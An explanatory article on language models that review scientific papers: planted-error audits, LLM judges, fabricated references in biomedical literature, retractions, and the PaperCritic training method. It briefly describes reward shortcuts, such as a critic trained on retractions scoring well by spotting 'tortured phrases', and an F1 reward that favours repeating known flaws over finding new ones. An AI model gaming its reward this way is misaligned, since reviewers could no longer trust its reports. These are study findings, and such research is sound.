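Some language models miss even plain contradictions when reviewing a paper unless they are told to look for them. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in machine-learning papers and confirmed that a reader could detect each one. Two open-weight models found 12.1% of the errors when writing an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to cross-check the paper's numbers and figures. In their ordinary reviews, neither model noticed any reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls when the tables show it rising. Providing the figures made detection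 worse. Both models are far behind the current best ones, so the percentages matter less than the effect of the instruction.

### An audit of twelve systems

The most informative test so far is the November 2026 audit by Zubeldia and colleagues. It used 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints, all posted after the training cutoffs of the models involved. For each paper, they kept one clean copy and made three altered copies, each with one citation, one numerical, one mathematical and one general error of varying severity. One paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, so there were 357 planted errors instead of 360.

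| Type | A subtle error | A blatant error |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | A cited result of 14.3% becomes 16.5% | A cited upper limit on cosmic-ray energy becomes a lower limit |
| Numerical | A ratio of 0.34 in the abstract becomes 0.35 | 14 dwarf galaxies in the abstract become 140 |
| Mathematical | A minor term changes sign | 1/(1 − v²) becomes 1/√(1 − v²) |
| General | "Effect" becomes "affect" | The abstract contradicts the results |

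The severity labels are only a rough guide to difficulty. Systems found the subtle general errors more often than the supposedly clearer ones, because many of the subtle ones were typos. A few planted errors may have been impossible to find. One changed a count of galaxies in a table from 47,279 to 47,269. Zubeldia and colleagues mention only a conflict with the abstract, but the abstract's total of approximately 290,000 fits either number.

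Skepthical's developers tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in single calls, once with a one-sentence request for a referee report and once with instructions of nearly 6,000 words. They also tested Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code with both prompts, three publicly available reviewers, and Skepthical itself.

Skepthical combines a general reading of the paper by models from three companies with three specialized checks.

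For mathematics, one model extracts the main equations and writes code to test them. A model from another company checks that the code matches the paper and that standard formulas quoted in the paper are in their usual form, because a derivation can be consistent and still start from the wrong formula. Computer algebra then tests whether, for example, the two sides of an equation are equal, and tries ten random sets of values for the variables. Another program checks the units.

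To check numbers, Skepthical has two models separately list statements that simple arithmetic can test, such as the total of a table column, and quote the passage containing each number. To avoid flagging misread digits as errors, it keeps a statement only if the two lists agree and a third model, given just the quotation, reads the same number. Python code then does the arithmetic.

To check citations, Skepthical uses a model to pick up to ten important statements that rely on other work. It downloads the cited papers from arXiv, and a model decides whether each paper supports the statement that cites it, using only that paper. A second pass can add up to three statements that look suspicious.

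Here is the share of planted errors that some of the systems found:

| System | All errors, astrophysics | All errors, machine learning | Citation errors, astrophysics | Citation errors, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% | 18.2% | 57.8% |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 61.0% | 73.3% | 26.7% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% | 22.2% | 28.9% |
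| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 40.7% | not tested | 8.9% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 11.9% | 11.1% | 4.4% | 0% |
| PaperAudit-Bench detector | 2.3% | 2.8% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 1.1% | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |

Skepthical's lead in astrophysics is statistically significant, but GPT-5.5's lead over it in machine learning is not. The choice of model mattered most. With the same short prompt, GPT-5.5 found five times as many errors as Gemini in both fields. Part of that gap may reflect what each model tends to include in a referee report, since the long prompt raised the share of errors Gemini found to 37% and 51%.

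Citation errors were the hardest to detect because the evidence is in another document. Claude Code could have downloaded the cited astrophysics papers but never did, whereas Skepthical has to download them. In machine learning, reading the cited papers gave no advantage. Anyone who knows the field could recognize 14 of the 45 citation errors there, compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics, and the models' knowledge of the machine learning literature also seems better.

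The two lowest scores belong to small open-weight models fine-tuned for reviewing. OpenReviewer-8B was trained on about 79,000 reviews of machine-learning conference papers, yet it found almost no errors, even in machine-learning papers. Its small size alone probably doesn't explain this. In a different test of 115 papers, each with one planted error, the similarly small *ProReviewer* (2026) found 27% of the errors, while the best of three review systems running on a far larger model found 21%. Some of the errors that *ProReviewer* missed appeared in its notes but not in its review.

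### Finding the right sentence

Skepthical's specialized checks contributed less than its design suggests. Of the errors that the system found in astrophysics, the citation check caught 11 of the 21 citation errors, and the numerical check caught 27 of the 36 numerical errors. The mathematical check caught only 7 of the 31 mathematical errors, and the general reading found most of the rest. The citation and numerical checks missed errors mainly because they had never selected the statements for checking.

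Results on isolated calculations also suggest that choosing what to check is a large part of the difficulty. *MedPhysBench* (2026) gave models single calculations from medical physics, some with a planted error. Five recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, detected at least 96.7% of the errors and wrongly flagged at most 4% of the correct calculations. Most of the errors were large, which made them easier to spot, but the models also didn't have to search through a 20-page paper to find the calculation.

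Most flags would still be false alarms if errors were rare. If 1% of calculations were wrong, a model that caught 96.7% of the errors and wrongly flagged 4% of the correct calculations would be right in only about 20% of its flags.

### Checking the judges

Language models also decided whether each system had found each planted error in the audit. Three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, compared the system's review with a description of the error and took a majority vote. If the result was uncertain, the Anthropic model judged the case again with the full paper attached. The three models agreed in 93.5% of the first votes.

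Judges did not noticeably inflate the scores by favoring reviews from their own company's models. Zubeldia and colleagues compared each judge's votes with those of the other two on the same errors. On average, judges credited their own company's models slightly less often than the other two did, by 1.4 percentage points in astrophysics and 0.2 in machine learning.

The comparison with human judgment covered only one astrophysics paper. One of the researchers repeated 132 of the judges' decisions without seeing their votes or knowing which system had written each review, and agreed with the judges on 127. In the other five, the judges had credited a detection that the researcher rejected, which raised average recall on that paper from 31.1% to 34.8%. If the judges were equally lenient on all the astrophysics papers, correcting for this would lower Skepthical's score in that field from 70.6%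 to about 63%. One paper is too little evidence to justify that correction, but it is a reason to be cautious about small differences in scores.

The judgments about false alarms are less trustworthy. On the clean copies, the judges rated fewer than 10% of flags as clearly false for most systems, and 2.8% and 4.0% for Skepthical in the two fields. But the judges agreed with one another much less about general flags than about planted errors (correlations of 0.32 to 0.58, compared with at least 0.90), and nobody compared these judgments with a human's.

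Mathematical flags accounted for half of all the false alarms. Pooled over the stronger systems, 30% of mathematical flags were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. A mathematical flag may therefore be easy to check but still unlikely to be right. However, Skepthical's own mathematics module judged these flags. It could easily repeat its own mistakes when judging flags it had raised, so the audit probably understates how many of Skepthical's mathematical flags were false.

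A low rate of false alarms is Skepthical's main advantage over a simpler setup. With a 471-word prompt that just described the four kinds of error, GPT-5.5 found 68.9% of the errors in astrophysics papers and 76.1% in machine learning papers, about the same as Skepthical. But 17% and 21% of its flags on the clean copies, respectively, were clearly false. Skepthical may well be worth $2.41 per paper, but independent experts should judge its flags first.

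### Have checkers improved since 2025?

The best recall rose from 21% on SPOT in May 2025 to 71% and 81% in the November 2026 audit. Better models probably explain part of this, but the tests are too different to show how much. SPOT includes duplicated images, which the audit does not. SPOT's errors were also ones the papers' authors had missed, while some of the audit's were typos or glaring contradictions. Even in studies that appeared within weeks of each other in late 2025, GPT-5 scored 39% on FLAWS and 60% on the errors planted by Bianchi and colleagues.

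How a system uses a model also affects how many errors it catches. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight subject areas. GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% of the errors when given each paper in a single prompt. OpenAIReview, a system that had the same model read one passage at a time and keep a running summary, caught 71.6%. Combining the results from six models raised this to 83.3%. But combining results also combines false alarms, which were already among the most common complaints from OpenAIReview's users.

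*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, by Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues at Google (2026), came closest to repeating an earlier test. It used 29 of SPOT's errors, all in equations or proofs from mathematics and computer science. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them in a single call. Google's tool, which divides a paper into sections and uses more computing power on the difficult ones, found 89.7%.

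Jayaram and colleagues list these results next to o3's 21.1% recall on the whole of SPOT, including the images. A fairer comparison is with o3's 63% on equations and proofs, but o3 had four attempts. They also used a more lenient grader, which accepted any logically equivalent description of an error, and they acknowledge that their numbers are not directly comparable with the originals. In the closest comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 36% of SPOT's equation and proof errors in four attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55% of a similar set in one. The improvement is probably real, although the lenient grader helped and the newer model may have seen SPOT in training.

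The simplest way to measure progress is to test old and new models on the same papers with the same grader, as Litvak did for a few models released only months apart. GPT-5.5 caught 66 errors without extra reasoning and GPT-5.4 caught 60, but Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52, fewer than the 59 caught by the older Opus 4.6. None of these tests on whole papers included GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.5, so the best checkers available now probably miss fewer errors than these results suggest.

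## What happens after a flag: corrections and retractions

Better checkers will improve the literature only if someone acts on their flags, and so far journals rarely have. No published correction or retraction appears to credit any of the large scans by language models, whether YesNoError's, the GPT-5 study of machine-learning papers or the astrophysics audit.

The best-documented case of a model's flag changing a paper is the cryptography preprint on SNARGs, whose authors removed its main claim. No journal had published it, so no editor had to decide whether to correct or retract it. Castillo-Ramirez confirmed five errors that AI had flagged in published mathematics papers, but mentions no published correction for any of them. He writes that journals rarely publish corrections and that many mistakes known to experts are never written down.

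People found the errors behind most of the other well-documented cases. Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026) describes a meta-analysis of ChatGPT in education that Springer Nature retracted about a year after publication. Two critics, Ingebrigtsen and Lukic, had pointed out that the paper's chart of the pooled results implied a different effect from the one reported, closer to 0.5. The meta-analysis also included a study that was itself retracted.

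| Paper | Outcome | Who found the error | Part that software played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black plastic study | Correction, December 2024 | A chemist | o1 found the error again later |
| SNARGs preprint | Authors removed the main claim | Google's language model | Found the gap, which two cryptographers confirmed |
| Meta-analysis of ChatGPT in education | Retraction, 2026 | Two critics | None reported |
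| *PNAS* commentary on the aging brain | Retraction, July 6, 2026 | The journal's editors | Microsoft Copilot had produced fake references |
| *Nature* study of drought | Retraction, September 2, 2026 | The authors | None reported |
| Three OpenAI manuscripts | Withdrawal, October 7, 2026 | Not reported | A model had written the manuscripts |

Software may have led to more corrections than the record shows, because retraction notices don't always name the person or program that found an error. According to Retraction Watch's *‘The exploitation still remains’*, researchers flagged problems in a paper on birdsong a year and a half before *Nature* retracted it, and the editors refused to credit them in the notice. An author who heard about a mistake from Black Spatula could also correct it without mentioning the project. Still, if the scans had led to hundreds of corrections, some would probably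 be traceable by now.

### From impossible means to 18 retractions

Older, rule-based checks have had larger consequences, most famously for Brian Wansink, who ran a food research laboratory at Cornell University. In late 2016 Wansink wrote a blog post praising a visiting researcher for getting several papers out of data from a failed experiment at a pizza buffet. Tim van der Zee, Jordan Anaya and Nick Brown then examined four papers based on that data.

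Their preprint, *Statistical heartburn*, appeared in January 2017 and listed about 150 inconsistencies, all found using only the published numbers. GRIM showed that some of the averages were impossible. Without any special test, readers could see that the number of diners differed within and between the papers, and that some statistical tests had more degrees of freedom than there were diners.

The inconsistencies showed that numbers were wrong but not why. Cornell's first review, in 2017, found mistakes but no misconduct. Meanwhile, critics found problems in many of Wansink's other papers, and journals began to correct and retract them. In 2018 the *JAMA* journals asked Cornell to verify six papers they had published. Cornell could not do so without the original data, which it did not have, and the journals retracted all six that September, 20 months after the preprint. A further university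 investigation concluded that Wansink had committed misconduct, and he resigned. The encyclopedia entry *Retracted paper* gives a total of 18 retractions.

GRIM helped to open the case, but the six *JAMA* retractions depended on whether anyone could produce the data, which a program cannot determine from the published paper.

### References to papers that don't exist

A fabricated reference ought to be much easier to act on than an impossible average, because anyone can search for the title. In May 2026 Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published an audit of such references in *The Lancet*. It covered 2.5 million biomedical papers in the open-access part of PubMed Central, an online archive. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how their system worked:

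1. It took the identifier given for a reference, such as a PubMed number, and looked up the paper that the identifier belonged to.
2. It compared that paper's details with those in the reference.
3. If they did not match, it applied filters to remove likely false alarms.
4. It searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar.

The system counted a reference as fabricated if none of the four databases contained the cited paper, and only as a reference error if the paper existed but the identifier belonged to a different paper. The system's precision was 91%.

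The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit.

The remaining 1.6% amounts to about 45 papers. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* that journals had retracted none of these papers for their fake references, and that none of the corrections addressed the references.

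Most of the publishers had probably received no warning about the fake references, since the audit had only just found them. The 98.4% therefore shows how seldom journals notice fake references on their own, not that publishers ignored more than 2,700 warnings. Measuring how journals respond to flags would require notifying them and counting again a year or so later.

Topaz's total is probably far too low. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in another 2.5 million papers, mostly preprints. They searched for each title in several databases and measured the share they couldn't find. Some references couldn't be matched even before language models spread, for instance because of formatting problems, so they used that earlier share as a baseline and counted only the excess. They estimate that the four collections they studied gained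 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025 alone.

Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central gained 8,140 fake references in August 2025, about twice as many as Topaz's group found in a large part of the same archive over three years. One likely reason is that Topaz's group could check only references with a usable identifier, which left out 23% of the 126 million they collected. Fake references may well be especially common among those left out. However, Zhao and colleagues' method would also count any increase since 2022 in references that are hard to match for other reasons. Theirs is still probably the better estimate of the total.

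Journal editors can use Topaz's smaller count to identify which papers to correct, but not Zhao and colleagues' result, because Zhao and colleagues do not classify individual references as fake.

Peer review doesn't remove many of these references either. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. Some fake references now have Google Scholar entries because several papers have cited them. This could make them harder to detect, since a checker may take the entry as evidence that the paper exists.

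### Why so little happens

Editors disagree about how journals should respond to a fake reference. In a commentary published with the audit, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, argued that journals should retract any paper containing one, because authors are responsible for everything in their papers. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, told Retraction Watch that the response depends on how much the reference supports the results (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026). Topaz similarly considers a correction more proportionate when the fake references are incidental. About 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fake references.

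Resnik and Topaz have the better argument. A made-up source for a background remark doesn't change an experiment's results, whereas a review article with 18 fake references out of 30, like one the audit found, has lost most of its evidence. But judging each case separately requires someone to read the paper and decide what the reference was meant to support. A correction may also be awkward to write, because a paper that never existed has no correct version to cite, so the authors have to find a real source for the claim or withdraw it.

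An important obstacle may be that nobody is clearly responsible for starting a correction. Topaz told ThePrint that most people assume someone is checking. STAT's *Mistakes Happen in Research But Corrections Often Don't* (2023) found little consensus even on how the correction process is supposed to work. The amount of work is probably a smaller obstacle. If an editor spent five hours on each of the 2,810 papers, the total would be about seven years of full-time work, which is not much when spread over the journals that published 2.5 million papers.

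Authors who ask for a correction can have trouble getting it published. According to Scientific American's *When Scientists Don’t Correct Errors, Misinformation and Deadly Consequences Can Follow*, the neuroscientist Marc Tessier-Lavigne tried to correct papers in *Cell* and *Science*. *Cell* initially told him a correction was unnecessary, and *Science* failed to publish one because of an editorial mistake.

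Retraction Watch reported that a paper in *Biology of Sport* by the journal's editor-in-chief cited 16 nonexistent sources. The publisher agreed to correct his papers after the site asked about them. In November 2025, *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* published a paper with five references that do not appear to exist, including one to an article supposedly by a founder of Retraction Watch. A year later, the journal had not updated the paper.

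Journals do retract papers for fake references when there are many of them or something else is wrong too. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes three such retractions. One was a *PNAS* commentary whose authors had asked Copilot to format references from a list of PubMed numbers and did not check the result. Most of the dozen or so references could not be found, and the authors had also broken the journal's rules by using AI to generate a figure. On May 28, 2026, the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a high school student's paper for unverified AI references, but it had also found evidence of manipulated peer review. The third paper, on fertility in Hong Kong, was retracted about two months after publication.

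Automated checks may do more good before publication, when authors have a strong reason to fix mistakes and nobody has to issue a notice. The publisher Taylor & Francis sends submissions with suspicious references back to their authors. The *Science* journals also check references with automated tools, and a spokesperson said the journals had not found a fake reference in any paper they had published. Castillo-Ramirez suggests that journals offer an AI check at submission and have referees examine any concrete objections it raises. Errors caught this way don't show up in retraction counts, so the lack of retractions doesn't show that automated checking is useless.

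### Retraction as a training label

Retraction is a poor label (the answer a model learns to predict) for whether a paper contains an error, even though retraction records are convenient for training a critic. A developer could give a model thousands of papers and reward it for predicting which ones journals later retracted. The records already exist, so no expert would have to judge each flag.

Retractions come late. In November 2026, Retraction Watch reported PubPeer's own figures on 20,784 papers that had comments on the site before they were retracted. The median time from first comment to retraction was ten months. That figure excludes the time before anyone commented, as well as papers still awaiting a decision. A developer training a critic on recent papers would therefore have to treat many faulty ones as sound.

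Retractions also happen for several kinds of reasons. Mole's *Do Innocent Errors Cause Most Retractions?* describes a study of nearly 4,500 papers retracted between 1928 and 2011. Fewer than half were retracted for questionable data or interpretations, and many were retracted for plagiarism, duplicate publication or authorship disputes. The mix has since changed. Annual retractions rose from about 1,600 in 2013 to 10,000 in 2023, mostly because of one publisher, Hindawi, according to the encyclopedia entry *Retraction in academic publishing*.

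In 2026 IOP Publishing retracted nearly 100 conference papers for "tortured phrases", awkward synonyms that writers use to get copied text past plagiarism detectors. One paper had "savvy lattices" instead of "smart grids". A critic trained on retractions could score well by recognizing such phrases without checking any calculations.

The worst problem is that most faulty papers are never labeled as faulty. Suppose 50 of 1,000 papers contain a serious error and journals retract one of the 50. A perfect critic would flag all 50, but a developer who treated retraction as the right answer would count 49 of those flags as false alarms and put the critic's precision at 2%. Training would then push the critic to stop reporting real errors. A fake reference is about as clear as an error can be, but the retraction record would not have identified any paper in Topaz's sample as faulty for having one.

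A detailed retraction notice is much more useful than the bare fact of a retraction. Retraction Watch's *Oxford researchers retract Nature paper on ‘atmospheric thirst’ for calculation errors* gives an example. The Nature paper had estimated how much droughts have worsened because the atmosphere is drawing more water from land, rivers and lakes. The authors found a coding error that selected data for the wrong dates. They had also averaged cells of a global grid without weighting them by area, so small cells counted as much as large ones, and one figure used values from an older version of their model. They say the errors change the percentages but not the conclusions.

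A developer could turn each of these problems into a separate training example, much as SPOT's builders did with author-confirmed errors. But the date error was in the code, so a critic that saw only the paper probably could not have found it. Neither of the journal's two referees raised any of the problems in the notice.

### What models know about retracted papers

In 2025, Mike Thelwall and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT would recognize problems in 217 retracted or criticized papers that had attracted a lot of public attention. They asked the chatbot to assess the quality of each paper 30 times. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the papers received relatively high scores (University of Sheffield, *New research suggests ChatGPT ignores article retractions and errors*).

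They also took 61 claims from the retracted papers and asked the chatbot ten times whether each was true. It agreed two-thirds of the time, including with at least one claim that researchers had shown to be false more than a decade earlier.

According to Library Learning Space's *Study finds the chatbot doesn’t acknowledge concerns with problematic studies* (2025), the model was GPT-4o-mini. It was a small model even then. Newer tools have done better, though not reliably. ChatGPT 5 answered all five set questions correctly for eight of 15 retracted articles, while three tools built for researchers did so for none.

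In Thelwall's later test, by contrast, models reported "clear errors" in most of the articles they read. The wording of the request may explain much of the difference, since models tend to praise a paper when asked to rate its quality and to report errors when asked for them. Neither response is a good guide to whether the paper is wrong. Retraction is a separate question, which a program can answer more reliably by looking the paper up in a database.

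### False accusations

A false flag harms a particular person. In July 2026 an anonymous complaint alleged that a book by Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, contained hallucinated references. The university referred the case to the national board that investigates research misconduct, as Swedish rules require. The board dismissed it, according to Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026). Dignum denied fabricating references and said she had made "ordinary editing mistakes". It is unclear whether the complainant used software, but an automated reference checker could easily prompt the same accusation.

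A flag can correctly identify an error and still mislead people about its cause. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* describes a geography paper with many incorrect references. The journal's investigation found that nobody had made them up. The authors had submitted correct references, and one author later introduced the errors by using ChatGPT to update the list. The publisher PLOS does not automatically treat fabricated references as misconduct, because misconduct involves intent, which the authors' institution has to judge.

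False alarms would also make automatic penalties dangerous. At 91% precision, about 360 of Topaz's 4,046 flagged references may be to real papers. If a journal followed Bauchner and Rivara's advice without checking the flags by hand, a paper with one flagged reference would have roughly a one in eleven chance of being wrongly retracted.

Projects differ in how they protect authors. Black Spatula's volunteers wrote to authors privately, giving them a chance to explain before anyone else saw the flag. Topaz would not name the publishers with the most fake references, because raw rates don't account for how many and what kinds of papers each publishes. Zhao and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting only totals. The astrophysics audit, by contrast, publicly listed papers by name under the heading of major errors, and Durrett complains that people then had to spend time fixing the AI's mistakes.

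If an author contacted privately does not reply, readers learn nothing about the error. Castillo-Ramirez proposes linking each paper to a public record that lists reported errors and whether each has been confirmed or fixed. Readers could then see a confirmed error without waiting for the journal. Developers would also get much better labels than retractions provide, because each entry would concern one error and rejected flags would stay on record as false alarms. But an unconfirmed flag could still damage an author's reputation, as the statcheck reports on PubPeer showed, so it would be safer to publish a flag only after someone has checked it.

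## PaperCritic: training a model to find flaws in papers

Retraction records make poor training labels, and nobody has built the public record of confirmed and rejected flags that Castillo-Ramirez proposes. Ryu and colleagues instead had a language model judge thousands of individual criticisms of machine-learning papers. They used its verdicts to train a small model, PaperCritic, rewarding it for finding flaws. PaperCritic beat much larger models on their test, which is impressive, but most of the evidence comes from language models judging other language models.

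### Why not imitate human reviewers?

Most earlier projects trained models to imitate human reviews. The survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026) describes CycleReviewer, which was trained to mimic human scores, and ReviewRL, which was trained to produce both good reviews and consistent ratings. *ProReviewer* (June 2026) still used agreement with human scores as part of its reward.

Ryu and colleagues reject this approach because human reviewers judge more than correctness. A reviewer may give a low score to a correct paper that is dull or badly written, and a model trained to match the score will learn to penalize those qualities too. The scores are also unreliable. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference had two committees independently review about a tenth of its submissions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that each time,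 one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

Another option is to use authors' replies to reviewers, as *GoodPoint* (2026) did to label which criticisms were valid and which led the authors to act. Ryu and colleagues consider these labels noisy, and authors have a reason to agree politely with someone who is deciding whether to accept their paper. Replies also exist only for criticisms already made, so they can't be used directly to score new ones that a model writes during training.

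### Two tests of a criticism

PaperCritic's training relies on two tests, and a good criticism passes both. A criticism is sound if its premises are correct, according to the paper or to knowledge in the field. It is substantive if it raises a moderate to significant concern that one of the paper's main claims, or the central evidence for it, may not hold.

Suppose a paper claims that a new method runs faster than the standard one. A complaint that the paper doesn't compare running times is unsound if one of its tables does. A complaint about a misplaced bracket may be sound, but it isn't substantive. If the authors ran the standard method on slower hardware, a complaint about that is both sound and substantive.

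A criticism is unsound if any of its premises is false. If no premise is clearly false but one can't be settled, the criticism counts as uncertain, which also fails the test. A complaint about missing evidence is sound if the evidence is missing. PaperCritic therefore targets gaps in an argument as well as outright errors, and many of its criticisms are not flags in the sense used for the GPT-5 checker.

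Ryu and colleagues developed the two tests by asking seven AI researchers to rate criticisms and explain their ratings. Every highly rated criticism passed both tests, and no low-rated one did. This separation is partly a result of their method, because Ryu and colleagues had first excluded any explanation based on novelty, interest or clarity.

### 23,215 labelled criticisms

The training data, called PaperSound-23K, covers 989 papers submitted to the ICLR conference between 2020 and 2023. ICLR had rejected about 60% of them. Ryu and colleagues built it in five steps:

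1. They collected the human reviews of each paper and had GPT-5.2 write further criticisms.
2. GPT-5.2 split the human reviews into individual criticisms.
3. They removed criticisms that did not concern the paper's soundness or that cited outside work.
4. GPT-5.2 listed each paper's three to six main claims and the evidence for them.
5. GPT-5.4 rated whether each criticism's premises were correct, how directly it bore on a main claim, and how much it would damage that claim if true.

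| GPT-5.4's verdict | Criticisms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and substantive | 6,286 | 27.1% |
| Sound but not substantive | 6,483 | 27.9% |
| Not sound | 10,446 | 45.0% |

The 45.0% combines the 25.9% of criticisms in which GPT-5.4 found a clearly false premise with the 19.1% it could not settle.

Even 25.9% may be too high. *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper with the same first author, had 15 graduate students judge reviews of 40 ICLR papers. The students found that 15.2% of the stated weaknesses were wrong or had an incorrect premise, and that the papers already answered 26.4% of the reviewers' questions. Together, these flawed weaknesses and questions made up about 18% of the points judged, so GPT-5.4 was probably stricter than the students.

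Of the sound criticisms, 94.6% clearly concerned a main claim, but only 49.2% were serious enough to count as substantive. A sound criticism's label therefore depended mostly on how serious GPT-5.4 judged the problem to be.

### How objective is the target?

Ryu and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's labels with three experts' ratings of 226 criticisms. GPT-5.4's judgments of whether a criticism was good had an average correlation of 0.624 with an expert's, compared with 0.597 between two experts.

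GPT-5.4 agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another, which is a reasonable argument for using it as the labeller. But the experts agreed with one another only moderately. If each expert called 27% of criticisms good, a correlation of 0.597 would mean that when one expert called a criticism good, another would agree about 71% of the time. A critic whose criticisms were all good according to one expert would then have a precision of only about 71% according to another.

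The experts disagreed most about severity, with a correlation of 0.557. Their agreement on whether the premises were correct was only slightly higher (0.640), which is surprising because whether a paper contains an experiment, for example, is a matter of fact. *ReviewScore* suggests this is because criticisms often rest on several premises, some unstated, and people weigh these differently when they give a single verdict.

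The target can still be useful with only moderate agreement. If experts disagree because of random mistakes, they will tend to cancel out over thousands of training examples. A single model's mistakes are more dangerous because they can be systematic. If GPT-5.4 regularly approves of some kind of bad criticism, training will teach the critic to write more of it, and a correlation of 0.624 doesn't show whether this is happening.

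### The F1 reward

OpenAI faced the trade-off between precision and recall with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. It paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and then rate critiques of the altered code, and used those ratings to provide the reward (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*).

CriticGPT caught more of the bugs inserted into code than paid human reviewers did, but it also flagged more bugs that didn't exist. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reported that people reviewing code with CriticGPT's help outperformed those without it 60% of the time. McAleese and colleagues could adjust a bonus for longer critiques to reduce either false reports or missed bugs at the expense of the other, but they did not know which balance was best.

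PaperCritic's reward fixes the balance with a formula. Suppose the model writes m criticisms of a paper, and the paper has n reference flaws, meaning criticisms in the dataset that GPT-5.4 had labelled good (about six per paper). Then

precision = (number of good criticisms) / m

recall = (number of reference flaws that at least one criticism covers) / n

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

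A criticism covers a reference flaw only if it expresses essentially the same concern and is at least as specific. A vague remark that the experiments are weak therefore covers very few flaws.

For example, suppose a paper has six reference flaws and a review makes five criticisms. Three of the criticisms are good, and the review covers two of the reference flaws. The table shows the review's F1 and how some changes affect it.

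| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original five criticisms | 60% | 33% | 0.43 |
| With five trivial criticisms added | 30% | 33% | 0.32 |
| Only one criticism, which is good and covers one flaw | 100% | 17% | 0.29 |
| The original plus a good criticism covering a third reference flaw | 67% | 50% | 0.57 |
| The original plus a good criticism of a flaw not on the list | 67% | 33% | 0.44 |

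F1 rightly penalizes both padding and excessive caution. But the last two rows show that repeating a flaw already on the list raises the reward by 0.14, while finding a real flaw that everyone missed raises it by less than 0.02. The program is meant to find errors that reviewers overlook, so the second increase should be the larger one.

Scoring criticisms directly has an advantage over judging a critic only by whether its advice helps. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) rewarded critics based on whether another model's revised answers to math problems were correct. The critics became either too reluctant to suggest changes or too eager, and training improved only when the reward also depended on whether they had judged the original answer correctly.

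### How the training works

PaperCritic starts from Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with four billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to imitate lists of good criticisms from the dataset, arranged so that neighboring criticisms address different claims where possible. The second stage is reinforcement learning:

1. The model writes six reviews of the same paper.
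2. One reward model judges whether each criticism is sound.
3. Another judges whether each criticism is substantive and which reference flaws it covers.
4. The program calculates F1 for each review.
5. The model becomes more likely to write reviews like the ones with the highest F1.

Two Qwen models calculate this reward in place of GPT-5.4. The soundness judge is another copy of Qwen3-4B, trained to reproduce GPT-5.4's verdicts, and a larger Qwen model calculates the rest. On papers held back for testing, the soundness judge's correlation with GPT-5.4 was only 0.41. The reward therefore only roughly approximates GPT-5.4's judgments, and GPT-5.4 itself agrees only moderately with experts.

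Even so, this weak judge made the critic much more precise. When Ryu and colleagues used an untrained copy of Qwen3-4B as the soundness judge, which had a correlation of about zero with GPT-5.4, the resulting critic had a precision of 20.4%. With the trained judge, precision was 47.4%. This is encouraging for training on imperfect checks, since a reward that is often wrong about individual criticisms can still improve a model.

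### Results on ICLR papers

Ryu and colleagues tested the models on 100 papers held out of training, with GPT-5.4 as the grader. The reported F1 is the average of the papers' individual F1 scores, so it differs from the F1 calculated from average precision and recall.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperCritic-4B | 47.4% | 51.4% | 45.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.0% | 55.2% | 39.3 |
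| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 73.8% | 39.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.0% | 49.4% | 28.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.8% | 44.4% | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 19.5% | 34.3% | 19.2 |
| PaperCritic-4B after the first stage only | 23.0% | 25.6% | 16.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 11.3% | 29.6% | 11.2 |

The strongest result is the small model's improvement in F1 from 11.2 to 45.1, most of which came from reinforcement learning. When Ryu and colleagues trained the same model with earlier methods, such as rewarding similarity to a reference review, the best F1 was 23.7.

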